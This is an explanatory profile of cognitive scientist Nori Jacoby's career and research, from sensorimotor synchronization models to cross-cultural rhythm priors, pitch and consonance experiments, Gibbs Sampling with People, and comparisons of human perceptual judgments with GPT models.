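# Nori Jacoby: career, collaborators and main works

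## Who is Nori Jacoby, and how did he get from Jerusalem to Cornell?

Nori Jacoby is a computational cognitive scientist who studies how experience and culture shape perception, especially of music. He is an assistant professor of psychology at Cornell University, where he heads the Cornell Computational Cognition (CoCoCo) Lab, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Music and Science. He trained in Jerusalem as a mathematician and then as a computational neuroscientist, held postdoctoral posts at MIT, Berkeley and Columbia, and led a research group in Frankfurt before moving to Cornell in 2024. His experiments combine machine learning techniques with fieldwork in several countries and online studies too large to run in an ordinary laboratory.

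In his short biography, *Nori Jacoby*, he puts internal representations at the centre of this research. An internal representation is the form in which a mind, or a computer model, holds what it perceives. Researchers can't observe one directly, so they infer it from behaviour. For example, if someone hears a tune in a shop and hums it at home, mistakes such as shrinking a wide leap or evening out a lopsided rhythm are evidence of how their mind stored the tune. Jacoby wants to know how far biology determines such representations and how far a person's surroundings do.

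### Mathematics, the army and a doctorate

Jacoby studied mathematics and physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 1998 to 2000 as a cadet in Talpiot, a selective Israeli military programme whose recruits take a science degree and then work in defence research. He then did an MSc in mathematics from 2001 to 2003. His curriculum vitae, on the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Dr. Nori Jacoby* page, lists two army prizes, for algorithmic development (2003) and creative research (2004), and the 2008 Margalit Prize for the music to Ruti Kanner's play *Go'al*.

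By then he had begun a doctorate in computational neuroscience (2007–2014) at the university's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences. His supervisors were Merav Ahissar, a psychologist who works on perception, including perception in dyslexia and autism, and Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist who applied information theory to learning and the brain. With Ahissar, Jacoby wrote critical reviews of cognitive training, on what it takes to show that a training procedure works. The largest group of his papers from these years is about tapping a finger to a beat.

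### Tapping to a metronome

Sensorimotor synchronization means moving in time with an external beat, and researchers usually study it by having people tap along with a metronome. Most people tap about 30 milliseconds early but perceive the tap and the beat as simultaneous. Their timing also varies from tap to tap. If they never corrected for this variation, the errors would add up and they would drift off the beat.

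A family of linear models describes the correction with a single number, α, the fraction of each timing error that a person removes at the next tap. Vishne, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Slow update of internal representations impedes synchronization in autism*, wrote the model like this:

*r*ₖ = −α*e*ₖ₋₁ + *T*ₖ + *M*ₖ − *M*ₖ₋₁

Here *r*ₖ is the interval that ends with tap *k*, and *e*ₖ₋₁ is the error of the previous tap, measured from the tapper's own average. *T*ₖ is the tapper's internal estimate of the metronome's interval (the "clock"), and *M*ₖ is the time the finger takes to move. Both are noisy. The finger term appears twice with opposite signs because a slow movement lengthens the interval before a tap and shortens the one after it.

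The error changes by the difference between the tapped interval and the metronome's, so without noise the model is *e*ₖ = (1 − α)*e*ₖ₋₁. If α = 0.4 and one tap lands 50 ms late, the next three land 30, 18 and about 11 ms late. The error stays constant when α = 0 and disappears in one step when α = 1. When α is above 1, the tapper overshoots.

In *Quantifying phase correction in sensorimotor synchronization* (2012), Repp, Keller and Jacoby treated α as a measure of how strongly perception and movement are coupled. They compared α values from musically trained people tapping along to a regular metronome, one whose beats occasionally shifted, and one that adapted to the tapper.

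Bruno Repp, a psychologist who specialised in musical timing, also joined Jacoby in 2012 to compare the four rival models then in the literature, each of which had two parameters. Jacoby and Repp rewrote all four in one general linear form and found that three were mathematically the same model. They tested the fourth, which Mates had proposed in 1994, with a metronome that alternated between two tempi, and its predictions failed on about a third of the trials. The three equivalent models also missed some features of the data. When Jacoby and Repp fitted each model to one part of the data and used it to predict the rest, no model did significantly better than the others.

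A model of this kind helps in the study of individuals only if researchers can estimate its parameters from their taps, which was known to be difficult. Suppose that two people's taps both scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 30 ms. The first person corrects 80 per cent of each error and has about 29 ms of clock noise and no finger noise. The second corrects only 40 per cent, with 17 ms of clock noise and 19 ms of finger noise. Under the model, both show a correlation of 0.2 between one error and the next. Their correlations differ only for errors two or more taps apart. At two taps, they are 0.04 and 0.12, and chance variation in a run of a hundred taps can easily hide a difference of that size, so it is hard to tell from the data which person corrects more.

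In *Lower Bound on the Accuracy of Parameter Estimation Methods for Linear Sensorimotor Synchronization Models*, Jacoby, Keller and colleagues (2015) proved that a better fitting method cannot remove this difficulty. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The difficulty comes from the structure of the models, and an extra assumption about the relative size of the two kinds of noise can resolve it. For example, assuming that finger noise is smaller than clock noise rules out the second tapper above. In *Parameter Estimation of Linear Sensorimotor Synchronization Models*, Jacoby, Tishby and colleagues (2015) then built a fitting method on such an assumption and checked in simulations that it recovers the parameters they had put in. They extended it to several people who adjust to each other, as in a musical ensemble, and suggested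 using it with clinical groups.

Vishne and colleagues took up that suggestion in their 2021 autism study. Two theories of perception in autism made opposite predictions about tapping. According to one, autistic people overestimate how fast the world changes and so give recent events too much weight, which would make them fully correct a timing error or even overcorrect. According to the other, they absorb recent events too slowly and would correct too little. The researchers had 47 neurotypical people, 32 people with dyslexia and 30 autistic people tap to a beat every 500 ms.

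All three groups tapped early by about the same amount, but the autistic group's timing varied more, with a median standard deviation of 41 ms, against 31 ms in the neurotypical group and 30 ms in the dyslexia group. In the fitted model, this difference came from α, which had a median of 0.27 in the autistic group and 0.37 in both comparison groups. Neither clock noise nor finger noise differed reliably. Three taps after a 50 ms error, a person with an α of 0.37 still has about 12 ms of it left, while a person with an α of 0.27 has nearly 20 ms.

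These results favour slow updating, though the difference between autistic and neurotypical participants is modest (p = 0.045) and the groups overlap a good deal. The difference in α between autistic and dyslexic participants was not significant (p = 0.078). The wider scatter appeared again in a second experiment, in which the metronome changed tempo. The analysis cannot separate a slow update of what people perceive from a slow update of their plan for the next movement, so the "internal representations" in the title may refer to either.

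### Sorting chords

Tishby's influence is clearer in a study of harmony that he and Jacoby completed in 2015 with the music theorist Dmitri Tymoczko. Music students learn to sort chords by function: tonic chords sound like home, dominant chords pull towards the tonic, and subdominant chords typically lead to the dominant. The three researchers wanted to know whether they could derive such a scheme from the music itself.

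They used the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby had helped to invent. It sorts items into categories by balancing two competing goals: simplicity, which means preserving little information about the exact item, and accuracy, which means preserving as much information as possible about a chosen target. For chords, the target can be the chord that comes next. Given items *X* and a target *Y*, the method looks for the categories *C* that minimise *I*(*X*;*C*) − β*I*(*C*;*Y*), where *I* is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) and β sets how much weight accuracy gets.

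The data included 371 chorales and eleven datasets from earlier publications. The chorales had 49 chord forms in the major mode alone. The method mainly recovered the textbook division into tonic, subdominant and dominant, so these categories summarize this repertoire efficiently. A corpus of written music provides little evidence about whether listeners think in the same categories.

### Priors and the game of telephone

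Jacoby's research then turned to listeners. In 2014 he went to MIT on a fellowship from his Jerusalem centre to work with Josh McDermott, who uses computational models to study hearing. In 2016 he was also a visiting fellow at Berkeley with Tom Griffiths, whose group builds probabilistic models of how people think and learn. His work with these two laboratories rests on two ideas that he has used ever since.

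One is the prior, which is what a perceiver expects before a stimulus arrives. A guest at a noisy dinner who half hears a request for "s-lt" passes the salt without considering silt. Formally, a prior is a probability distribution over possible stimuli, in this case high for salt and close to zero for silt. The perceiver combines the prior with sensory evidence, and relies on the prior more when the evidence is poorer.

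The other is serial reproduction, an experimental version of the children's game of telephone. A participant copies a stimulus, then the same person or someone else copies that copy, and the chain continues. (The rhythm papers call it iterated reproduction.) Each copy shifts slightly towards what the copyist expected, and the shifts accumulate. Suppose a rhythm has intervals of 400 ms and 600 ms, and the copyists all expect two intervals of 500 ms. The first interval starts 100 ms too short. If each copy keeps 70 per cent of the previous deviation, the shortfall drops to 70, 49 and then 34 ms, and is less than 3 ms after ten copies. The arithmetic is the same as in the tapping model, with the expectation replacing the metronome.

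Real chains are noisier, and people expect more than one rhythm, so the copies cluster around several rhythms. The share of copies near each one estimates the prior, provided that people weigh expectation against evidence roughly as the theory assumes. Jacoby and McDermott applied the procedure to rhythm in different cultures. Jacoby also worked with Griffiths, Thomas Langlois and Jordan Suchow to apply it to people's memory for where things are in a picture.

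Later in 2016 he became a Presidential Scholar in Society and Neuroscience at Columbia. The university's *Nori Jacoby* page lists his project, "The Cultural Foundations of Auditory Processing", alongside the names of Ana María Ochoa, a professor of music, and Sarah Woolley, a professor of psychology. His curriculum vitae gives 2018 as the end of the fellowship, while Columbia's *PSSN Alum Nori Jacoby Publishes Paper* (2019) gives 2019. The earlier date fits better with his next job.

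### Frankfurt and the move to Cornell

That job began in November 2018, when he became a research group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, according to Columbia University's *Nori Jacoby* (2018). His group, Computational Auditory Perception, argued that standard methods simplify the stimulus too much, as the institute's *Research Group Computational Auditory Perception* page explains. A voice conveys emotion through pitch, loudness and many other things together, and an experiment that varies only pitch misses most of this. The group designed procedures in which each response determines the next stimulus, so that participants' choices steer the experiment through a large space of sounds or images. In one of these procedures, Gibbs Sampling with People, participants adjust one feature at a time. The group also worked on PsyNet, a platform for running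 such experiments online.

Jacoby also did some of this research in person. Max Planck Research's *A Sense of Rhythm* (2022) describes him and his Frankfurt colleague Rainer Polak recording three drummers, two singers and several dancers in a rented kindergarten in Bamako, the capital of Mali. They attached sensors to the drumheads to pick up the vibrations directly, and one dancer wore a suit with seventeen motion sensors so they could relate her movements to the drumming. The two also collected data regularly in Bolivia, with comparison groups in Germany, Bulgaria, the United States, Britain and Uruguay.

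On 29 May 2023 Jacoby announced on X that he would become an assistant professor in Cornell's psychology department in autumn 2024, and that his group would move there but also continue in Frankfurt through 2025. He took up the post on schedule. Cornell University's press release of 20 September 2024, *Empowering online communities with NSF grant* (2024), uses his new title, and on 3 October he was advertising doctoral and postdoctoral places in the new laboratory. The Frankfurt institute now lists his group among its former groups.

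Jacoby continued his research programme at Cornell. In *PhD and Postdoctoral Opportunities at the COCOCO lab at Cornell*, a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, he offered recruits the same mixture of machine learning, massive online experiments and fieldwork, and sought a postdoctoral researcher in collective action and creativity. That post was part of the project described in the press release. The US National Science Foundation funds the project, which Jacoby shares with partners at Princeton, the City University of New York and the University of California, Davis. They aim to develop algorithms that improve collective evaluations, such as crowd-sourced feedback, so that communities can rely on them in running their own affairs.

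### The people he works with

Every paper on Jacoby's curriculum vitae has at least one co-author. The thirteen people below appear repeatedly there or in the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio*, and several of them began as members of his Frankfurt group.

| Person | Where they met or first worked together | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Merav Ahissar | Hebrew University, as his doctoral supervisor | Tapping models, dyslexia, autism |
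| Naftali Tishby | Hebrew University, as his doctoral supervisor | Tapping models, harmony |
| Bruno Repp | Tapping research during the doctorate | Comparing and fitting models of synchronization |
| Josh McDermott | MIT | Rhythm and pitch across cultures |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Visual memory, similarity judgments, language models |
| Rainer Polak | Studies of Malian drumming, from 2016; later colleagues in Frankfurt | Ensemble timing, rhythm across cultures |
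| Peter Harrison | Frankfurt group; now at Cambridge | Gibbs Sampling with People, consonance, singing |
| Raja Marjieh | Frankfurt group; then a doctoral student at Princeton | Consonance, similarity judgments, language models |
| Manuel Anglada-Tort | Frankfurt group; then at Goldsmiths, London | Online tapping experiments, chains of singers |
| Pol van Rijn | Frankfurt years, from 2020 | Emotion in speech, synthetic voices, conversational tone |
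| Harin Lee | Frankfurt years, from 2021 | Mood in pop songs, consonance, singing |
| Ilia Sucholutsky | Papers with Griffiths, from 2022 | Similarity judgments, comparing human and machine representations |
| Ofer Tchernichovski | A study of songbirds and infants, 2013 | Birdsong rhythm, online governance, collective intelligence |

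## What do people from different cultures share when they hear music?

Every known society has music, but most experiments on music perception have tested listeners in Western Europe and North America. If those listeners all hear something the same way, the reason could be human biology or the similar songs they grew up with. Jacoby has tried to separate the two by giving the same simple tasks to people whose music differs. He began with rhythm, using a method he and McDermott introduced in *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017). Jacoby, Polak and colleagues then used it in 15 countries for *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (2024).

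### The rhythm experiment

A computer picks three random time intervals that add up to 2,000 ms, each at least 300 ms long. The participant hears them over headphones as a cycle of three clicks that repeats ten times, and taps along on a padded sensor with a microphone inside. The software averages the taps to find the three intervals the participant produced. Those intervals become the next stimulus, and the participant taps along again. Five rounds make a chain, and each new chain starts with a new random rhythm. In the 2024 study, each person did 10 to 30 chains.

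Because the total is fixed, every possible rhythm is a point in a triangle, with the even rhythm 1:1:1 in the middle. The researchers plot each chain's rhythm after the fifth round. They then smooth the points into a map with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each point with a small hill and adds up the hills, so the map is high where many chains ended.

If listeners are Bayesian, this map approximates *p*(*s*), their prior over rhythms *s*. A listener hears *s* imperfectly, as *x*, and taps a rhythm *s*′ that might have caused *x*, choosing it with probability

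*p*(*s*′ | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *s*′) *p*(*s*′)

Suppose the rhythms at the start of a round already follow the prior. Then each pair of *s* and *x* occurs with probability *p*(*s*)*p*(*x* | *s*), and going back from *x* to a rhythm by Bayes' rule gives *p*(*s*) again. So a round leaves this distribution unchanged and moves any other distribution closer to the prior. After enough rounds, the random starting point no longer matters, and each reproduction is in effect a random draw from what the listener expects. This assumes the prior stays the same throughout the session.

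In an invented example, the computer picks intervals of 620, 480 and 900 ms, and the listener expects a 1:1:2 rhythm, which at this length means 500, 500 and 1,000 ms. If each round removes 30 per cent of the remaining distance, the first copy is 584, 486 and 930 ms, the second is 559, 490 and 951 ms, and the fifth is about 520, 497 and 983 ms. Real responses are noisy, so repeated chains from this starting point would yield a distribution of rhythms, mostly around 1:1:2.

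### Boston and the Bolivian Amazon

The first participants were American college students. According to MIT News' *How the brain perceives rhythm*, their rhythms ended up close to small-integer ratios that are common in Western music (1:1:2 and 2:3:3), but not to ones that are rare in it (2:2:3, 2:3:2 and 3:2:2). Musicians and non-musicians gave similar results.

Jacoby and McDermott checked that they were measuring more than tapping habits. American participants who repeated a syllable instead of tapping produced a similar distribution. People also found it harder to tell two rhythms apart near a peak than far from one, as expected if perception pulls neighbouring rhythms towards the peak. The results were quite different when participants copied spoken phrases instead of clicks, so these expectations seem to be specific to music rather than common to all timed sounds.

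Jacoby and McDermott then ran the experiment with the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon who hear little Western music. The Tsimane' participants' priors also peaked at small-integer ratios, but at a different set, which fits the few existing records of Tsimane' music. With only two societies to compare, the researchers could not say where the ratios came from. They did not exclude a biological bias, but thought the priors might simply reflect the rhythms people hear around them.

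### Thirty-nine groups

The 2024 study covered 39 groups on five continents, including villagers, townspeople, students, dancers, and musicians trained in local or Western styles. In every group the chains gathered in distinct peaks, although the procedure would also have let them spread evenly over the triangle or along ridges. The concentration was strong: the fullest third of the triangle held at least 61 per cent of the final reproductions, and the highest peak was at least five times as high as an even spread would be. The reproductions in every group were also closer to small-integer ratios than expected by chance. Thirteen of the groups repeated the task at double speed, with the same outcome.

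All 39 groups had peaks at 1:1:1 and 1:1:2. People from many cultures also shared some inaccuracies. In rhythms such as 1:2:3, they lengthened the shortest interval slightly, which made the rhythm more even. European musicians do the same when they perform.

Beyond these two rhythms the groups differed, most of all in how much weight they gave to 3:3:2. This rhythm, which Cuban musicians call the *tresillo*, is found in much sub-Saharan music and the styles that descend from it. It was strongest among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali, where Jacoby and colleagues recorded the local repertoire and found a prominent 3:3:2 pattern in 46 per cent of the excerpts. It was also strong among musicians in Botswana, Uruguay and Brazil and among jazz musicians in the United States and Britain. The difference between groups from African and Afro-diasporic traditions and all the others was large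 (Cohen's *d* = 2.60, a difference measured in standard deviations). The 2:2:3 rhythm, which the Boston students had failed to produce, was prominent among traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana, whose music uses it (*d* = 2.17).

The most unusual peak was at 7:2:3, in Mali. Some drummers recognised the rhythm during the session as Maraka, a popular dance piece. Afterwards the researchers synthesised the rhythm at the centre of the peak and played it to the drummers, who again identified it as Maraka. All three Malian groups gave 7:2:3 more weight than groups elsewhere did (*d* = 2.33). Exposure can evidently create a rhythm category even at a complex ratio.

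Local music is the most likely source of these differences, but language also varies from place to place and might contribute. The Malian musicians, dancers and students speak nearly the same languages, yet their priors clearly differed. Students in Japan and South Korea had priors that the researchers could not distinguish from those of American students. These results are evidence against a strong effect of language, but a weak one remains possible because the team did not choose its groups to separate language from music.

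### Students and online volunteers

The Japanese and Korean students were part of a wider pattern. Student groups from different countries were more similar to one another than non-student groups from those countries were (*d* = 1.06), and online groups were more similar to one another than groups recruited in person were (*d* = 1.46). The researchers measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

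The team also compared each group's results with those of US students. Students elsewhere were much closer to the US students than other participants were (*d* = 2.7), and so were online participants (*d* = 1.86). Age does not explain this, since the differences remained among people between 20 and 40. Students and online participants also named more similar favourite genres from country to country than other participants did.

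Psychologists recruit most of their participants from these two populations. If Jacoby and his colleagues had done the same in all 15 countries, they would have found the shared peaks but missed much of the variation. This also matters for Jacoby's own work, because he has run many of his largest experiments online.

### Why whole numbers?

None of this explains why the peaks lie at small-integer ratios in the first place. Ravignani, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?*, suggested that the ratios might follow from two general facts about timing, without any special preference for whole numbers. People sort durations into a few categories, such as short and long. And their timing errors grow in proportion to the duration, so that a category centred on μ has a standard deviation of *s*μ, where *s* is about 0.025. In a simplified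 form of their equation, two neighbouring categories meet *c* standard deviations from each centre, and the ratio between the centres is

*r* = (1 + *sc*) / (1 − *sc*)

A ratio of 2 needs a *c* of about 13.3, while a *c* of 10.4 gives a ratio of 1.7, and the equation gives no reason to prefer the first value. The equation explains why categories might be spaced by ratios, but not why those ratios should be simple. Ravignani and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis for later simulations and experiments.

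*Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm* (Di Stefano, Large and Spence, 2026) draws on neural resonance theory, which holds that oscillations in the brain lock on to periodic sounds, most stably when the periods form a simple ratio. The paper applies the same principle to chords. Di Stefano, Large and Spence interpret the 2017 and 2024 studies to mean that biology favours simple ratios and culture adjusts how strongly each one appears. This conclusion is firmer than the one Jacoby and his co-authors drew.

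A third possibility is that people learn the ratios from music. In *Modeling enculturated bias in entrainment to rhythmic patterns* (2022), Kaplan, Cannon and colleagues built a model listener that follows a rhythm by matching it to the best fit among several familiar patterns. They gave it patterns from the notated music of different cultures and no other preference for simple ratios. In simulations of Jacoby's task, the model reproduced both the shared peaks and some of the culture-specific ones, so exposure to music could be enough to produce the priors. But notation contains only integer ratios, and the simulation can't explain how those ratios got into the music.

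Movement is another possible explanation, because walking and drumming are periodic and some rhythms may be easier for a hand to produce. Jacoby and colleagues responded with two findings. First, musicians tapped more precisely than non-musicians in 20 of 21 comparisons within a country, yet in South Korea, Japan and the United States the priors of Western-style musicians and non-musicians did not differ significantly, although the Japanese comparison came close (*p* = 0.051). If noise in hand movements shaped the peaks in the priors, the musicians' greater precision should have changed them. Second, the priors predicted judgments that involve no tapping. In an earlier experiment by Desain and Honing, Western musicians had notated rhythms from all over the triangle. Priors from Western groups predicted the boundaries between the notated categories better than priors from non-Western groups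 did. Nobody could run the matching test elsewhere, because it requires participants who use Western notation.

The reply works well against the explanation that clumsy fingers are responsible. The researchers accept that movement planning in the brain, which tapping and speaking may share, may still contribute. The reply is also weak against Ravignani's proposal and neural resonance, since both concern perception as much as movement.

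The Malian rhythm 7:2:3 is a complicated ratio, but it fits on an even train of twelve pulses grouped as 2+2+3, 2 and 3. People may favour rhythms that they can build from small groups of even pulses, and simple ratios may be common because there are many ways to build them. Tests with young children could help show how much of this is learned. Earlier studies found that American and Turkish adults differ in their sensitivity to 2:2:3, while infants in the two countries do not.

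### Singing back two notes

To study pitch, the team asked people to sing instead of tap. In *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing* (2019), Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues played pairs of pure tones to 43 Tsimane', 41 American non-musicians and 38 American musicians, and asked them to sing back what they heard. The tones came from eight ranges between 60 and 11,500 Hz. Most were far outside anyone's vocal range, so participants had to move them into their own, and how they did so is evidence of how they represent pitch.

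One question was how people judge whether two pairs of notes are the same distance apart. In Western music, they are if their frequencies have the same ratio. If someone hears 800 and 900 Hz and starts singing at 160 Hz, the second note should be 180 Hz. On the mel scale, which is based on how the inner ear lays out frequencies, it should be 217 Hz. The ratio, or logarithmic, scale fitted best in all three groups. A control experiment ruled out that people were only matching the largest interval they heard to the widest one they could comfortably sing.

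The groups also all copied tones much less accurately in the highest range, above 7,500 Hz, although they could hear them. The limit was no lower for the Tsimane', even though the instruments of theirs that the team could find stay below 2,000 Hz, while Western instruments reach about 4,000 Hz. This suggests that the limit comes from biology rather than from the music people know. The cause may be the auditory nerve, whose firing stops keeping time with very fast vibrations.

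The Americans and the Tsimane' differed in how they treated octaves. Two notes are an octave apart when one has double the frequency of the other, and Western musicians give them the same letter name. Americans tended to sing a note with the same name as the one they had heard, musicians far more often than non-musicians. The Tsimane' showed no such tendency, even when the researchers used richer tones or three-note melodies, or looked only at the half of the group who were about as accurate as American non-musicians. Recorded feedback in their own language on how well they were matching made no difference either.

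Jacoby and colleagues think that octave equivalence, or hearing notes an octave apart as alike, probably depends on musical experience. Tsimane' melodies span a small range, and people seem rarely to sing in groups, so singers have little reason to match a note at the octave. But singing is only an indirect measure of whether the Tsimane' hear octaves as alike. Among Americans, those who matched octaves in song also rated melodies an octave apart as more similar (*r* = 0.59), which links the singing to perception. The team did not give the Tsimane' the rating task because "similar" is hard to translate reliably. The Tsimane' also rarely matched the exact pitch of notes within their own range, so they may hear octaves as alike but have trouble singing the pitch they intend.

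### Which chords sound pleasant

Notes an octave apart also sound pleasant together, at least to Western listeners, and theorists since Pythagoras have credited the simple ratio of their frequencies. Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, including Jacoby, tested whether the ratio is enough to explain this in *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms* (2024). They ran 23 online experiments and collected 235,440 judgments. In most of the experiments, people heard two notes and rated how pleasant they sounded together. The interval could be anything from 0 to 15 semitones (an octave has 12), including values that fall between the keys of a piano.

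A musical note is made up of several frequencies, called partials. On a typical Western instrument, these are whole-number multiples of the lowest one, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz. There are two theories of consonance. According to the first, two notes sound rough together when some of their partials nearly coincide, because these interfere and produce fast beats. According to the second, listeners like harmonicity, meaning that the combined partials resemble those of a single note. Both theories predict that listeners will prefer simple frequency ratios between ordinary notes, so the researchers created unusual notes to tell the theories apart.

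The researchers put the *n*th partial at *f*₀γ^(log₂ *n*), where *f*₀ is the lowest frequency. When γ is 2, the note is ordinary. When γ is 2.1, the partials spread out, and the second lies 12 log₂ 2.1, or about 12.84, semitones above the first. The partials of two such notes line up only if the octave is stretched by the same amount. Listeners' favourite "octave" moved close to this value, from 12.04 semitones to 12.78. Interference models predict the shift, but harmonicity models do not. The shift also appeared with three-note chords in an experiment using Gibbs Sampling with People, where participants took turns adjusting one interval at a time.

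The results of other changes to the tones supported harmonicity as an explanation. Interference models predicted that making the upper partials quieter would reduce the differences between intervals, but when the researchers did this, the differences stayed as large as before. Listeners also still preferred the octave and the fifth with pure tones, which have no upper partials.

Near the octave, ratings peaked at 11.94 and 12.08 semitones, on either side of the exact ratio, which neither theory predicted. Such slight mistunings make the sound pulse slowly, or beat. The two peaks disappeared with pure tones, which do not beat in this way. Marjieh and colleagues therefore built a model that combines a liking for harmonicity, a dislike of fast beats and a liking for slow ones. It accounts for most of the results but underestimates how much the octave's peak flattens when the upper partials are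 removed.

It is uncertain how far the model applies outside the West. The stretched and compressed notes had the same effect on 68 listeners in South Korea, but most of them presumably knew Western music. Nearly all the other participants were Americans taking part online, the kind of sample that understated variety in the rhythm study. McDermott's group had earlier found that the Tsimane' like dissonant chords as much as consonant ones.

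One experiment suggests how instruments might have shaped a musical tradition. The bonang, a set of small gongs in the Javanese gamelan, has partials that are not whole-number multiples of a single frequency. The researchers paired an imitation of its sound with an ordinary note, and American listeners' ratings peaked at 2.6, 4.8 and 12 semitones. The Javanese *slendro* scale has notes near 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12. Few of these listeners can have known gamelan music, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the match. However, the ratings had no peaks near 7.2 or 9.6, and the experiment included no Javanese listeners.

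## How has he compared human and machine perception?

Comparing a person with a machine first requires a map of what the person represents. Jacoby had made such maps for rhythm, and with Griffiths he extended serial reproduction to visual memory. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 experiments with 9,202 participants. People saw a picture with a dot on it for one second, then put the dot back from memory. On each picture about 500 dots started at random places, and over 20 copies, each by a different person, they drifted to landmarks such as the corners and edges of a triangle. Other participants judged whether a dot had moved, and they were more accurate near the landmarks. In the rhythm experiments, people had found it harder to tell stimuli apart near a peak, so responses can drift toward places where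 people are either more or less accurate. The researchers concluded that the visual system spends more of its limited capacity on landmarks. When they cut the viewing time to a fifth of a second, the pattern of landmarks became simpler, which fits this explanation.

### One slider at a time

Serial reproduction only works with things people can reproduce. Almost anyone can tap a rhythm, but few people can draw a serious face, though most can recognise one. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, including Jacoby, introduced a method (GSP) that requires only recognition. It is named after Gibbs sampling, a standard way for a computer to sample from a complicated probability distribution by changing one variable at a time, but in GSP participants make the changes.

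One of their test words was "lavender". A computer can describe any colour on a screen by its hue (an angle from 0 to 360 around the colour wheel), its saturation and its lightness (both from 0 to 100). Suppose a chain starts at a random colour, a dark, vivid green with hue 120, saturation 90 and lightness 30. The first participant has a slider that changes only the hue, and moves it to 270, the best match for lavender among these dark, vivid colours. The second participant starts from that violet and lowers the saturation to 50. The third raises the lightness to 80, which makes the colour a pale purple. The fourth gets the hue slider again and may prefer 260 now that the colour is pale. Each chain in the experiment had 30 steps, or ten rounds of the three sliders.

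People do not always choose the best position. Harrison and colleagues assumed that the chance of choosing position *i* on the slider is

*p*(*i*) = exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ)

Here ℓ is how well the stimulus fits the word, and γ is how consistent the choices are. If a slider had only three positions, with fits of 2, 1 and 0, participants would choose them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time when γ is 1. When γ is 3, they would choose the best one 95 per cent of the time. The rule follows if each person picks the position with the highest score, which is ℓ plus random noise from a particular distribution. The noise represents errors of perception and judgment as well as differences of opinion between participants.

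If every choice follows this rule, a long chain visits each colour in proportion to exp(γℓ). This holds for much the same reason as it does for rhythm, except that each participant redraws only one feature, from its distribution given the other two. Since each step comes from a different person, the result describes a category that the group shares. Researchers can also show the same slider to several people and pass on their average answer. This cancels some of the noise and effectively raises γ, so the chain stays closer to the best examples.

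In the older method, Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, participants choose between the current stimulus and a random variation on it, and their choice goes on to the next round. This follows the same rule as the slider method, GSP, but with only two positions. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, and the chain moves slowly if the variations are small. Harrison and colleagues ran both methods with eight words, including "chocolate", "eggshell" and "sunset", and a new group of 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched. GSP reached good colours sooner and received higher ratings. Averaging ten people's answers at each step raised the ratings further. A slider trial takes longer than a two-colour choice, but GSP still did better after the researchers allowed for this, and also when they changed the size of the variations and the wording of the question.

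The project comprised 25 experiments with 5,178 participants and went beyond colour. In one study, 110 people adjusted seven properties of recorded sentences, such as speed and pitch range, to make the speaker convey an emotion. Earlier research had mostly relied on actors, whose performances may be stereotyped. Other participants adjusted musical chords and faces, including images from a neural network called StyleGAN, where the sliders controlled the network's internal dimensions. The method can find only what its sliders can produce, and its results reflect the people who take part. Harrison and colleagues warned that results from male voices may not hold for female ones, and that their colour results may not hold in other cultures, which divide up colours differently.

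Since the method needs only choices, a language model can take part. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, ran both procedures on GPT-4, using colour codes in place of sliders, and compared the results with the 2020 human data for six of the words. As with people, the chains settled faster under Gibbs sampling, but the two-choice method came closer to the human colours for most words. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the distance for lavender was 0.81 with two choices and 0.97 with Gibbs sampling, and no method got below 0.80 for any word. Sparse data may explain part of these large distances, because the researchers spread 500 answers per chain over 1,800 small regions of colour space.

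### Similarity without senses

Researchers can also map a representation by asking people how similar things are. For a set of 14 colours, people rate each of the 91 pairs. Multidimensional scaling then places the colours as points, with similar ones close together. People find violet and red fairly similar, even though they are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so the colours form a wheel rather than a line. Researchers don't have to tell participants about the wheel or ask them which features of a colour matter.

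In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find out how much of the perceptual world can be recovered from text. Jacoby and Griffiths were among the five authors. The models read text descriptions of the stimuli, such as the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Each prompt described the task, gave three pairs with human ratings as examples, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data on six kinds of perception, four of which are aspects of hearing.

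| Kind of perception | Stimuli | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 musical tones | .92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | .89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | .84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | .57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | .54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | .42 | GPT-3.5 |

The correlation of .57 for consonants is less modest than it seems, because people do not agree perfectly about them either. In the preprint of the study, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) split the human raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The reliability was .90 for pitch and .46 for consonants, the two sets of ratings they had collected themselves. Averages from half a group are noisier than averages from the whole group, so the journal version applies a standard correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which raises the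 figures to .95 and .63. GPT-4's correlations with the human ratings were close to both figures. The preprint also gives a higher correlation for colour, .89.

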